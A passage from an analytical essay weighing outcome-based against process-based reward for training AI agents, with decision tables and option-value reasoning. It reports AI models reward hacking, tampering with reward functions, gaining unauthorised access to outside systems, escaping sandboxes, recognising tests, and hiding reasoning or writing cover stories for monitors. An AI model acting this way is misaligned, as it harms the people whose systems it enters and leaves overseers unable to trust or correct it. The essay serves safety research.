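A developer that ignores every risk of, say, 0.1% or less could still take on a much larger risk over many releases. If it accepts a 0.1% risk with each of fifty releases, the total comes to nearly 5%.

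The better reply is that the choice of reward regime doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. With r = 0.4, process reward is the better choice at p = 6% if D is above 28, and at p = 1% if D is above 167. Someone who takes the loss of human control seriously can reach those values of D without assuming astronomical numbers. If p were one in a million, the objection would apply, and the developer would have good reason to distrust its own calculation.

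Exaggerating D also does limited damage here. A developer that wrongly chooses process reward loses c, which is 1, whereas a regulator that bans a technology because of an exaggerated disaster may lose nearly everything the technology would have produced. If r is above 1, no value of D makes process reward the safer choice, because D multiplies the risk that process reward adds as well as the risk it removes.

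### What if the inputs are wrong by a factor of ten?

Nobody knows p, r or D to within a factor of ten, so a threshold of 1.7% looks more precise than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. It mentions an alternative, robust decision making, which tests each option across many plausible futures and is widely used in planning for climate and disaster risks. The paper adds that the method's suitability for frontier AI remains largely untested.

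The table gives a small version of such a test. It shows the expected harm that process reward prevents, p(1 − r)D, for the three estimates of p and the three of r, with D = 100. The disadvantage of process reward is 1 on the same scale, so process reward is the better choice wherever the entry is above 1.

| | r = 0.25 | r = 0.55 | r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| p = 6% | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
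| p = 29% | 21.8 | 13.1 | 4.4 |

Process reward is the better choice in five of the nine cells. If D is 10, it is better in only two, and if D is 1,000, it is better in all nine. The objection is therefore serious for a company that counts only its own losses, because any of the uncertain inputs could change its decision. It matters much less for a company that counts everyone's losses. If D is 27,000 and the other inputs are at their middle values, the estimate of p would have to be several hundred times too high to change the answer.

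An error in r is different in kind because the value of process reward depends on 1 − r, which could be zero or negative. Better information about r might therefore show that process reward is worthless, whatever the other numbers are. The nine cells also leave out this possibility, because all three guesses for r are below 1.

Uncertainty about p alone does not make an expected value unusable, because the expected loss is proportional to p and so depends only on p's average. Someone who is 90% sure that p is 0.1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20% should use about 2.1%, which is above the break-even point. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that outcome reward is safe and still have good reason not to use it.

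But averaging each input separately can mislead. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, agents are still easy to oversee, so p is 1% and r is 0.2. In the other, agents understand their work better than their overseers do, so p is 11% and r is 0.9. The averages are the middle values, 6% and 0.55, and with these the simple formula gives 2.7 units of harm prevented by process reward. The true figure is the average of the harm prevented in each world, 0.8 and 1.1, or 0.95, which is less than the loss from using process reward. If process reward works worst where the danger is greatest, as it might given the argument about overseers, the simple formula overstates its value.

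Minimax regret is less sensitive than expected value to errors in D and r. In the two-state table, it still selects process reward if D is ten times smaller or r rises to 0.9, but not if both happen. In exchange, the developer ignores what little evidence there is about p. A ceiling on the probability of harm is the most sensitive to errors, because the developer has to know that probability to tell whether a regime passes, and a tenfold error turns 6% into 0.6% or 60%.

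Expected value is the most defensible of the three rules if it is calculated over a range of joint guesses about the inputs, rather than from one best guess for each. Its answers are rough, but a developer can see which guesses produced them and dispute those guesses. Manski points out that, whichever rule is used, a choice can be called reasonable but not optimal when neither option is better in every state.

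### What the table leaves out

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the possible mistakes in a much bigger decision, whether countries should sign a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. If they wrongly refuse, humanity goes extinct. If they wrongly halt, they lose the economic, scientific and medical benefits of further progress and may fall behind countries that carry on. A developer that adopts process reward also risks losing benefits and falling behind competitors, but on a smaller scale.

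Weaker agents would produce fewer medical discoveries as well as less revenue. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery" for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only people who already exist, it concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent in the present circumstances.

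We can add Bostrom's concern to the table by counting lives, using assumptions that favour speed. Suppose that advanced AI would end all deaths, that about 60 million people die each year until then, and that losing control would kill all eight billion people alive. A 10% slowdown over three years would delay the benefits by 3.6 months, during which 18 million people would die. At the middle values, process reward cuts the risk by 2.7 percentage points and saves 216 million lives on average, twelve times as many as are lost to the delay. At the sceptical end, with p = 1% and r = 0.85, it saves only 12 million, so outcome reward is better. At the middle values, the delay would have to exceed 3.6 years to reverse the choice. It would have to be much longer for someone who also counts future generations, because extinction would prevent those lives too.

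**Capability loss in the dangerous state.** The table uses the same c in both states. It could be higher in the dangerous state, because a developer might need capable agents to find the flaws in its other agents or to defend against them. But process reward prevents 60 units of harm on average in that state, so c would have to be sixty times higher to make outcome reward the better choice. That seems unlikely for a 10% loss of capability, so a higher c would probably narrow the gap without closing it.

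If agents trained on approval seem safer, their developer may give them more freedom. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that accepting risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity and that selfish actors should be willing to accept even bigger ones, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. If process reward cuts p from 6% to 2.4% and the developer then gives its agents enough extra access to double the risk, p rises to 4.8%. In effect, r rises from 0.4 to 0.8, though the developer benefits from the extra access.

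**A less careful rival.** The most serious omission is that a slower developer may lose its lead. Let q be the extra chance that a rival gets ahead because the developer adopted process reward, and suppose the rival's agents would cause the harm with the alarmed probability of 29%. At p = 6% and r = 0.4, the developer's own agents would cause it with probability 2.4%, so each time the rival takes the lead the risk rises by 26.6 points. Process reward then pays only if

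p(1 − r)D > c + 0.266qD.

With D = 100, this means that q has to be below about 10%. Raising D further can lift that limit only to about 14%, because the rival's harm grows in proportion to D. Forgone benefits, by contrast, add to c, which a large enough D can outweigh.

The chance of losing the lead depends on how big it is. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. A 10% slowdown over three years would use up nearly four months of that lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a country deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence and finds that pausing becomes its best response once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold. The paper sets that risk at 15%, well above the roughly 5% that median forecasts give for extinction, because it also counts permanent loss of human control. A high enough risk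 can therefore justify holding back even when a rival might not, unless the rival's lead would bring about the same disaster.

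## When is it worth waiting for better evidence?

The calculations so far assume that a developer chooses a reward regime once, for three years. The developer could instead choose one for now and choose again once researchers know more about scheming. If one regime might cause irreversible harm in the meantime, the developer has a reason to start with the other, even when p is below the break-even probability.

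### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered an owner who can develop a tract of wild land now or wait. An owner who waits can use anything they learn later about the wilderness's value to decide whether to develop it, but an owner who has already built can't act on that information. Arrow and Fisher showed that even an owner who doesn't mind risk should therefore subtract something from the expected benefit of building now. They called this amount quasi-option value. It is a kind of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

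Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, from the same year, showed that a planner who makes the usual mistake of replacing uncertain quantities with their averages and treating those as certain will choose the irreversible option too often. The decision table can mislead a developer in a similar way, because it applies today's p to the whole three years.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their simplest example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100 with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth −1,600 + 2,200 = $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 0.5 × (3,000 − 1,600/1.1), or about $773. The firm should wait, although building now would be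 profitable.

The answer changes if the firm can sell the factory back for what it paid. It can then build at once, earn the first $200, and sell the factory if the price falls. This plan is worth about $827. So uncertainty justifies waiting only if the firm can't reverse the investment.

### What a developer can take back

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. If the developer dislikes the results of the latest training, it can discard the current version and resume from an earlier one.

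In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after its staff saw signs of reward hacking, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the training environments to keep it from learning them again.

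That reversal was easy because the signs were obvious and appeared early. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic noticed the tendency to hack rewards only late in training. A schemer would be harder to catch because it would not write notes to the reviewer.

Discarding a checkpoint also doesn't reverse effects outside the training run. If a model has copied itself to a computer that the developer doesn't control, deleting the original leaves the copy running. A developer can withdraw a released model that runs only on its own machines, but it can't recall published weights or undo what the model did in customers' systems before the withdrawal.

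Successor models are a less obvious case. A model used inside the company may write the training code for the next model, generate its training data or help judge its behaviour. A schemer doing this work could pass on its goals to successors that would remain after it was deleted. This kind of work is already common enough to matter. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on an Anthropic model, cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI research inside Anthropic is going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to three times. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a more general comment by an Anthropic spokesperson to Axios: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

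Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately. It judges that the company's defences would probably stop catastrophic harm of either kind from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in some contexts. For severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive, the closest category to a schemer, it calls the defences only "somewhat likely" to work, though it considers such misalignment very unlikely.

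Training on outcomes is itself reversible. The irreversible steps come when a developer gives the trained model access to something outside the training run, which can happen well before release. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still undergoing internal evaluation.

### A choice in two periods

Suppose the three years are split into two periods of eighteen months, with half of c and half of D falling in each. As before, r = 0.4, c = 1 and D = 100, so using process reward for one period costs 0.5, and dangerous agents do 50 units of harm per period. This example uses the sceptical estimate of p, 1%, which is below the break-even probability of 1.7%.

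If the developer learns nothing along the way, the average losses are the same as in the decision table, 1.0 for using outcome reward throughout and 1.4 for process reward. Using process reward for only one period gives an average loss of 1.2, so outcome reward throughout is best.

Suppose that after the first period the developer learns for certain whether outcome reward is dangerous. If it started with process reward, there is a 99% chance that it learns outcome reward is harmless and switches, having lost 0.5. There is a 1% chance that it learns outcome reward is dangerous and stays with process reward, for a total loss of 1 + 40 = 41. The average loss is 0.495 + 0.41 = 0.905.

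The value of starting with outcome reward depends on whether the developer can still stop the harm after learning that the agents are dangerous. If the agents have already escaped or built their successors, the developer can't prevent the second 50 units of loss, and the average loss stays at 1.0. If the developer can still stop them, it switches to process reward and loses 50 units in the first period and 20.5 in the second, so the average loss falls to 0.01 × 70.5 = 0.705.

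| First regime | Nothing learned | Truth learned, early harm can't be halted | Truth learned, early harm can be halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.705 |
| Process reward | 1.2 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

Comparing the columns shows that starting with process reward has an option value over outcome reward only if the harm can't be halted. Learning the truth saves a developer that started with process reward 0.295. If the harm can be halted, it saves a developer that started with outcome reward the same amount, so outcome reward keeps its original lead of 0.2. If the harm can't be halted, only the developer that started with process reward can use the information, and the 0.295 it saves is larger than outcome reward's lead.

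When early harm is irreversible, the prospect of better evidence changes the best first move only if p is between about 0.84% and 1.7%, the usual break-even probability. In that range, the developer should start with process reward, though it would choose outcome reward if no better evidence were coming. Below 0.84% it should use outcome reward either way, and above 1.7% it should start with process reward either way. The range is higher when process reward works less well. With the doubtful guess for r, 0.85, it runs from about 3.4% to 6.7%, which includes the middle estimate of p. A developer that accepts that estimate and doubts that process reward does much good therefore has the most reason to consider waiting.

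The evidence also has to come soon enough. At p = 1%, starting with process reward is worthwhile only if the developer learns whether the danger is real within about the first 21 of the 36 months. If it takes longer, the developer gives up too much capability in the 99% of cases where there is no danger.

In the example, waiting is better by only 1.0 − 0.905 = 0.095, or $2.85 billion if c is $30 billion, as it was for the company in the earlier example. If waiting also weakens the company's position by more than that, for example because customers move to a competitor for good, it becomes the worse choice. It also becomes the worse choice if it raises the chance that a less careful rival takes the lead by only about 1 in 300, assuming the rival's agents would cause the harm with the alarmed probability of 29%.

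### Evidence that only outcome reward can produce

Arrow and Fisher's landowner learns what the wilderness is worth just by waiting, but a developer may not learn whether outcome reward produces schemers that way. If the only way to find out is to train capable models with outcome reward, a developer that starts with process reward has learned nothing new by the end of the first period. It then switches to outcome reward, since p is still 1%, and its average loss is 1.2. It would have done better to use outcome reward from the beginning.

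One option is to train on outcomes in a sealed experiment while using process reward for the agents that do real work. Anthropic did something close to this in what seems to be the loophole experiment that Financiarul relayed. It trained an Opus-sized model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable, then tested it in simulations where another language model played every outside system. The trained model attacked these systems, tried to break out of its simulated sandbox, and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did none of this to the same degree.

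The result isn't evidence about scheming, because the model's goal was to do well on the immediate task. But researchers could use the same sealed set-up to look for long-term goals.

At p = 1%, an experiment like that is worth doing only if it is cheap and safe. Suppose the experimental model, if dangerous, has a probability x of escaping and doing the full harm. This adds at most 0.01 × x × 100, or x, to the developer's average loss. Even if the experiment costs nothing, the developer can be sure that it lowers the average loss only when x is below 9.5%. The escape at OpenAI makes it hard to assume that containment will be that reliable.

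A sealed experiment will also usually be smaller than the run it is meant to inform. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI accepted the same difficulty in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller ones (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). If dangerous goals appear only above a certain scale, small runs that show no sign of them could make a developer overconfident.

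Most developers train on outcomes, so a developer that uses process reward could also learn from its competitors' models without giving anything up. But competitors decide what they disclose, and one that found a schemer might have reasons not to disclose it.

### How soon could evidence arrive, and could a developer trust it?

The example optimistically assumes that the truth comes out completely. Suppose instead that tests at the end of the first period detect the danger with probability s and never give a false alarm, and that the developer switches to outcome reward if they find nothing. Starting with process reward then has an expected loss of 1.2 − 0.295s, which is below 1.0 only if s is above about 68%, so waiting is worthwhile only if the tests catch more than about two-thirds of dangerous cases. False alarms matter less. If the tests catch every dangerous case, waiting is still worthwhile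 when up to about one in five harmless cases raises an alarm.

Nobody knows s for schemers, and even simpler misbehaviour can go undetected for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. One involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic didn't discover it until August, after it had developed later models, including Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set. A broader search of 481 million transcripts found no further case as severe. Anthropic also says that its auditing before release did not warn it that misalignment this severe was present. These models were not hiding what they did, so the evidence was already in the transcripts. A developer that waits for better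 evidence has to allow for similar delays in finding it.

Models' ability to recognise tests makes the problem worse, and running more tests may not help. A capable model probably recognises the same kinds of test every time, so the twentieth test adds little to the first. By contrast, if a schemer had an independent 50% chance of recognising each test, twenty tests would almost certainly catch it off guard. A developer could build tests from real transcripts to make them harder to distinguish from real work, or it could monitor real work closely instead. Monitoring is harder to fool, but it finds the danger later, possibly after the model has taken an irreversible step.

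Reading the model's reasoning avoids some of this, as long as the reasoning is honest. Mills's unnamed sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" for the monitors. The sources may be describing rare cases, and Axios gives no rates. The accidental grading that Redwood Research criticised is another reason to doubt that the reasoning is honest.

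Tools that examine a model's internal activity are more promising because the model doesn't control what they show, at least not in the way it controls its words. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case from an early version of Mythos Preview. The model added code to a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the code and described this as harmless tidying. Nothing looked wrong on the surface, but internal signals that researchers associate with concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and a tool that translates internal activity into words produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for the step. Anthropic said such cover-ups were extremely rare and was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by bad means, not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal.

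These tools would help if they could tell a model that hides a shortcut from one that hides a lasting goal. Researchers could test them on planted schemers, such as the Kimi K2.6 model with the implanted goals. One team would train a mixture of schemers and honest models, and a second team would try to tell them apart. The share of schemers the second team caught would give a first estimate of s. That estimate would probably be too high, since the team would know what sort of thing to look for, but a result far below 68% would still show that waiting for tests is a poor plan at p = 1%.

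An experiment of that kind might take months, but ruling out scheming would take much longer. One convincing case of outcome reward accidentally producing a schemer could settle the matter quickly, while each clean result only lowers p. If tests catch 70% of dangerous cases, a clean result lowers p from 1% to about 0.3%, or from the middle estimate of 6% to about 1.9%, which is still above the break-even probability.

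### Decision points in training

Better evidence helps a developer only if the developer stops to consider it. One way to make developers do this is to require a written safety case at set points. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries.

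OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, while the model is still in training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to full safety cases but concedes that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It says it is still working on the framework.

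The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises what OpenAI thinks such documentation should cover. Developers would remove flawed tasks from the training data, penalise attempts to hack the environment, and keep graders from seeing the chain of thought. They would store transcripts where nobody can alter them and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which this recognition blocks further progress.

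Of these, the blocking level is the most interesting for choosing a reward regime, because it concerns whether the evidence is reliable. Suppose a developer decides in advance not to continue training if a model notes in more than 30% of evaluations that it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra would not have passed, with a rate of 41% to 51% in Apollo Research's evaluation. The developer could then pause the run, or return to a checkpoint and continue with process reward. The developer should not simply train until the figure drops below 30%, because the model might stop writing down what it has noticed.

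Frequent decision points also make it easier to reverse course. A developer that reviews a run every two weeks, and discovers a problem at the first review after it appears, loses at most about two weeks of training. A developer that reviews only at the end of a three-month run may have to discard all of it, and will be tempted to explain the problem away. Anthropic admits to a milder version of this. Its human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated flags on flawed training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

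The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which leaves out the steps that are hardest to reverse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research in sealed environments to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before release. The review before internal use deserves the strictest standard, since that is when a model could begin to shape its successors. OpenAI says that these requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

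A safety case can still fail in the same way as the two-period example, because it has to rely on the same tests. If those tests catch half of all schemers, even a well-written case will miss the other half. The company that wants to continue also writes the case. At OpenAI, the company's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board may review the decision. Reviewers could guard against a biased case by asking what evidence would have led the company to stop, and whether its tests could have produced that evidence.

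## Can one training programme use both kinds of reward?

So far we have assumed that the developer uses one regime for everything it trains, at least until its next decision point. But a training run includes many kinds of task, and the developer can reward them differently. It could split the tasks between the regimes, let each reward reinforce only the few steps before it, start with outcome reward and switch later, or keep outcome reward and repair the grader. Mixing is worthwhile only if it works better than either regime alone.

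To compare the options, let one point be 1% of the value that agents would produce under outcome reward. The earlier example put the harm at 100 times a 10% capability loss, or 1,000 points. If p is 6%, the middle estimate, outcome reward loses 60 points on average. Process reward, with c at 10 points and r at 0.55, loses 10 + 0.55 × 60 = 43 points on average.

### Splitting by task

Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, defended the first option in a 2025 forum exchange. He doubted he would ever have opposed outcome reward on short tasks with verifiable results, and said he cared much more about which reward is used on long, fuzzy ones. Under this design, a coding agent would earn reward for passing hidden tests when fixing the invoice bug, and for an overseer's approval when planning a six-month overhaul of the billing system.

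The split puts process reward roughly where agents misbehave most. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard for a program to check. Process reward also does the least harm to capability there. With the mix of tasks used earlier, using process reward on everything lowers capability by 11.5 points, while using it only for the slow or vaguely measured 30% raises capability by 1.5 points.

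The developer gives up some protection by using the split. Process reward everywhere prevents 0.45 × 60 = 27 points of harm. If the split keeps a share s of that protection, its average loss is 58.5 − 27s, compared with 60 for outcome reward and 44.5 for process reward. The split therefore beats outcome reward even if s is zero, and beats process reward if s is above about 52%.

Whether s is that high depends on whether habits learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. The evidence is mixed:

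- Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, followed up a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack their coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated settings.
- EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, found that the answer depends on the model family. Models from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family extended a habit of hacking to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.
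- Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack unit tests. Both had become more sensitive than the originals to what they believed about the grader, so they seem to have learned more than a handful of coding tricks.

The most useful evidence for this design comes from Hacker Opus, the nickname of a model that Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it was no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with the plot if the prompt said that its answer would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

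This is reassuring for ordinary conversations but a problem for the split, because the long tasks have a grader too. A model that has learned on short tasks to give graders whatever they reward would probably treat the overseer the same way, and MONA would discourage only deceptions that take several steps. OpenAI has seen training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, so the habit also appears in models that researchers did not deliberately train to have it.

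Carry-over should matter less for scheming if Carlsmith is right that long tasks are what encourage long-term goals. In the middle row of the earlier table for r, 78% of the protection comes from making reward-seekers safer and 22% from making schemers less likely. Even if the split keeps all the protection against schemers, it still has to keep about 38% of the protection against reward-seekers to beat process reward, and nobody knows whether it would.

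A developer could test this with fairly little effort by adapting the set-up in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). At every step of training on hackable coding tasks, the researchers added 125 one-turn requests and had the model answer each one eight times. These answers made up about a quarter of the text the model produced, and a judge graded them against a constitution, a written set of principles. In a control run, another judge graded ordinary chat for helpfulness, which separates the effect of the constitution from that of extra training. Replacing the chat with long tasks graded by approval would show whether cheating on the code spreads to those tasks.

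The developer also has to decide correctly which tasks get which kind of reward. The questions that led agents to attack Hugging Face had definite answers, so they would have counted as checkable. But they were not short tasks in any useful sense, because the agents had enough time and tools to reach another company's systems.

### Choosing a horizon

MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning are two ends of a range. Farquhar and colleagues define a version in between, M-step myopia, which trains each action on

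rᴵᵢ + γrᴵᵢ₊₁ + … + γᴹrᴵᵢ₊ᴹ + rᴬᵢ₊ᴹ₊₁,

the rewards for the current step and the next M steps, plus the overseer's approval at the step after that. If M is 3 and the invoice agent runs its tests three steps after an edit, the test result counts towards the edit. A result ten steps later doesn't.

A developer could also shorten the horizon by reducing γ, but that only shrinks the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward fifty steps away still counts for about 0.5% of its value, so a large enough one could be worth pursuing. A cut-off reduces that weight to zero, but rewards past the horizon still affect how the agent will behave within it, because each later action is itself trained to look M steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues find the result hard to predict but think it is probably more benign than optimising for the whole episode.

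In the toy grid, longer horizons generally improved performance and made cheating more common. The table shows how the same tradeoff might look for a real agent. The values of c and r are invented, and the last three columns give the average loss in points.

| Horizon | c | r | p = 1% | p = 6% | p = 29% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 10 | 0.55 | 15.5 | 43 | 169.5 |
| Five steps | 6 | 0.60 | 12 | 42 | 180 |
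| Twenty steps | 3 | 0.75 | 10.5 | 48 | 220.5 |
| Whole episode | 0 | 1 | 10 | 60 | 290 |

Five steps is the best of these horizons if p is between 2% and 8%, and twenty steps is best between 1.2% and 2%. Outside those ranges, one of the pure regimes is best. An intermediate horizon helps only if the first few extra steps recover a lot of capability and add little risk, and even then the gain may be small, such as one point at p = 6%. If some profitable cheat takes only four steps, r might be 0.75 at a five-step horizon, and the loss would rise to 51.

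A developer could start by considering the worst thing the agent could do before the overseer next judges its work. MONA already requires each step to be too small to do unacceptable damage, and the same limit makes sense for the whole horizon. An agent might be allowed five edits to a file in a sandbox between judgements, but not five commands on a live server.

Below that limit, the developer could train small models at several horizons and compare their training reward with their scores on held-out tests. A horizon is too long if the two diverge, as they did under ordinary reinforcement learning in MONA's coding task. The developer should then choose a horizon well below that length and repeat the comparison for each new model, because a more capable agent can do more in the same number of steps. This method would miss a cheat that also scores well on the held-out tests, and it provides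 no evidence about schemers.

Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, is less hopeful about finding a suitable horizon without making the agent less capable. He lists myopia, pessimism and imitation of humans as ways to keep an agent from seeking complete control over its reward, and says that all three appear unavoidably to reduce its capability.

### Switching when agents become more capable

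Farquhar and colleagues advised against MONA in early 2025 because agents were weak, their work was low-stakes and developers could probably still catch reward hacking in time. Their advice amounts to a plan to use outcome reward now and process reward later.

The first two reasons largely no longer apply to the most capable agents of late 2026. Agents have broken into other companies' systems, and they help build their successors. OpenAI applies its strictest security rules to all work involving its Astra models because they may have a critical level of cyber capability.

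Evidence on the third reason is mixed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports tests by Gray Swan, a startup that assesses AI risks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward 0.8% of the time, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. Some developers have evidently found ways to reduce the kinds of cheating that outsiders can measure. But Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own incidents, and the company says that monitoring and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance.

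The 2025 advice therefore still seems right for agents that do short jobs in closed environments, but no longer for agents that work for hours with network access or contribute to training new models. Even in 2025, Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for safety properties where a developer can't accept even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust its monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. Avoiding unauthorised access to other people's computers is now one of those properties.

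A switch can also come too late, because process reward fully rewards a model that already schemes. Take two generations of models, the first with p at 0.5% and the second with p at 10%, and count 1,000 points of harm for each model that schemes. Outcome reward for both loses 5 + 100 = 105 points on average, and process reward for both loses 12.75 + 65 = 77.75. Switching from outcome to process reward after the first model loses 5 + 65 = 70, less than either. But if the second model inherits habits from the first, through training data or shared weights, its r will be above 0.55. At 0.63, switching is no better than using process reward throughout, and at 0.9 it is no better than using outcome reward throughout.

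The trigger should therefore come before the dangerous capability, and the new regime should apply from the start of a model's reinforcement learning. Capability is a better trigger than observed misbehaviour, which may fall because the model has learned to hide it. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a partial precedent. The company acted on a capability that Astra "may" have and kept a significant number of jobs paused until they met new security requirements, but it did not change the reward.

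### Repairing the grader

The fourth design keeps outcome reward but tries to avoid rewarding cheating. In Knox's reading of the July test, an agent caught cheating scored no worse than one that admitted failure, so the obvious fix is to penalise agents that are caught.

Let an apparent success earn 1 and an honest failure 0. If the grader catches cheating with probability d and then deducts k, cheating earns on average

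(1 − d) − dk.

This is below zero only if k > (1 − d)/d. The penalty must be more than 4 if the grader catches one cheat in five, and more than 19 if it catches one in twenty.

That requirement applies to a task the agent can't solve. If the agent has an even chance of solving the task honestly, cheating must earn less than 0.5, and at d = 0.2 a penalty above 1.5 is enough. Impossible tasks need the largest penalties. This fits Anthropic's finding that environments where the agent can cheat, or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

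False alarms mean that large penalties also reduce the reward for honest work. If the grader also flags an honest attempt with probability f, the penalty has to exceed (1 − d)/(d − f), and no penalty works if f is as high as d. At d = 0.05 and f = 0.02, the penalty has to exceed about 32. An honest success would then earn only 0.98 − 0.02 × 32 = 0.34 on average, and training might teach the agent to avoid anything that looks unusual.

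The more serious problem is that d can fall during training. Christiano warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), according to the summary of his lectures, that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A penalty of 5 is enough to deter cheating at d = 0.2, where cheating earns −0.2 on average. If the agent finds subtler cheats and d falls to 0.05, cheating earns +0.7 on average under the same penalty. This can happen without the agent reasoning about detection, because training discourages the cheats that the grader catches and reinforces those it misses.

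The average value of d can also mislead. The grader might catch a quarter of cheats on most tasks but none on a tenth of tasks. If the agent can tell which tasks are in that tenth, it will learn to cheat on them, however large the penalty.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, try to avoid teaching models to hide their cheating. When the monitor flags a cheat, training may change only a designated set of the model's parameters, which the researchers later delete. The cheat is still rewarded, so the model has less reason to look for one the monitor would miss. In their experiments, deleting the parameters could also prevent cheats the monitor had never detected, presumably because the same parameters had absorbed a more general tendency to cheat. They used only small models and simple monitors.

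A developer can also audit its training environments to remove opportunities to cheat. Fortune (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have named their training environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them. In April 2026, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repair.

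Anthropic suspects that this work prevented more severe incidents, because its released models behave better than Hacker Opus. But the released models had ordinary training, while Hacker Opus was deliberately trained on a high concentration of bad environments, so the comparison doesn't show how much a few remaining flaws matter. If a company runs 20,000 environments, 10% have flaws and an audit finds 90% of them, 200 flawed environments remain. Those could matter, because Qwen3-4B quickly learned to exploit one loophole, though every task it practised on had that loophole.

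**Inoculation prompting** leaves the loophole in place but changes the training prompt to ask for the cheat. A model that cheats is then following instructions, so it is less likely to learn to cheat against people's wishes. In a summary of one such experiment, Anthropic reports that a model trained on examples of test hacking, with prompts that requested the hacks, did not learn to hack.

The wording of an inoculation prompt can vary widely. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses prompts ranging from a request to hack whenever possible, with the explanation that this helps the developer find weak environments, to a statement that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack. Inoculation protects the model's character better than its skills, because an agent that earns its reward by hacking still gets no practice at solving the problem. Inoculation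 also gives a schemer no reason to change.

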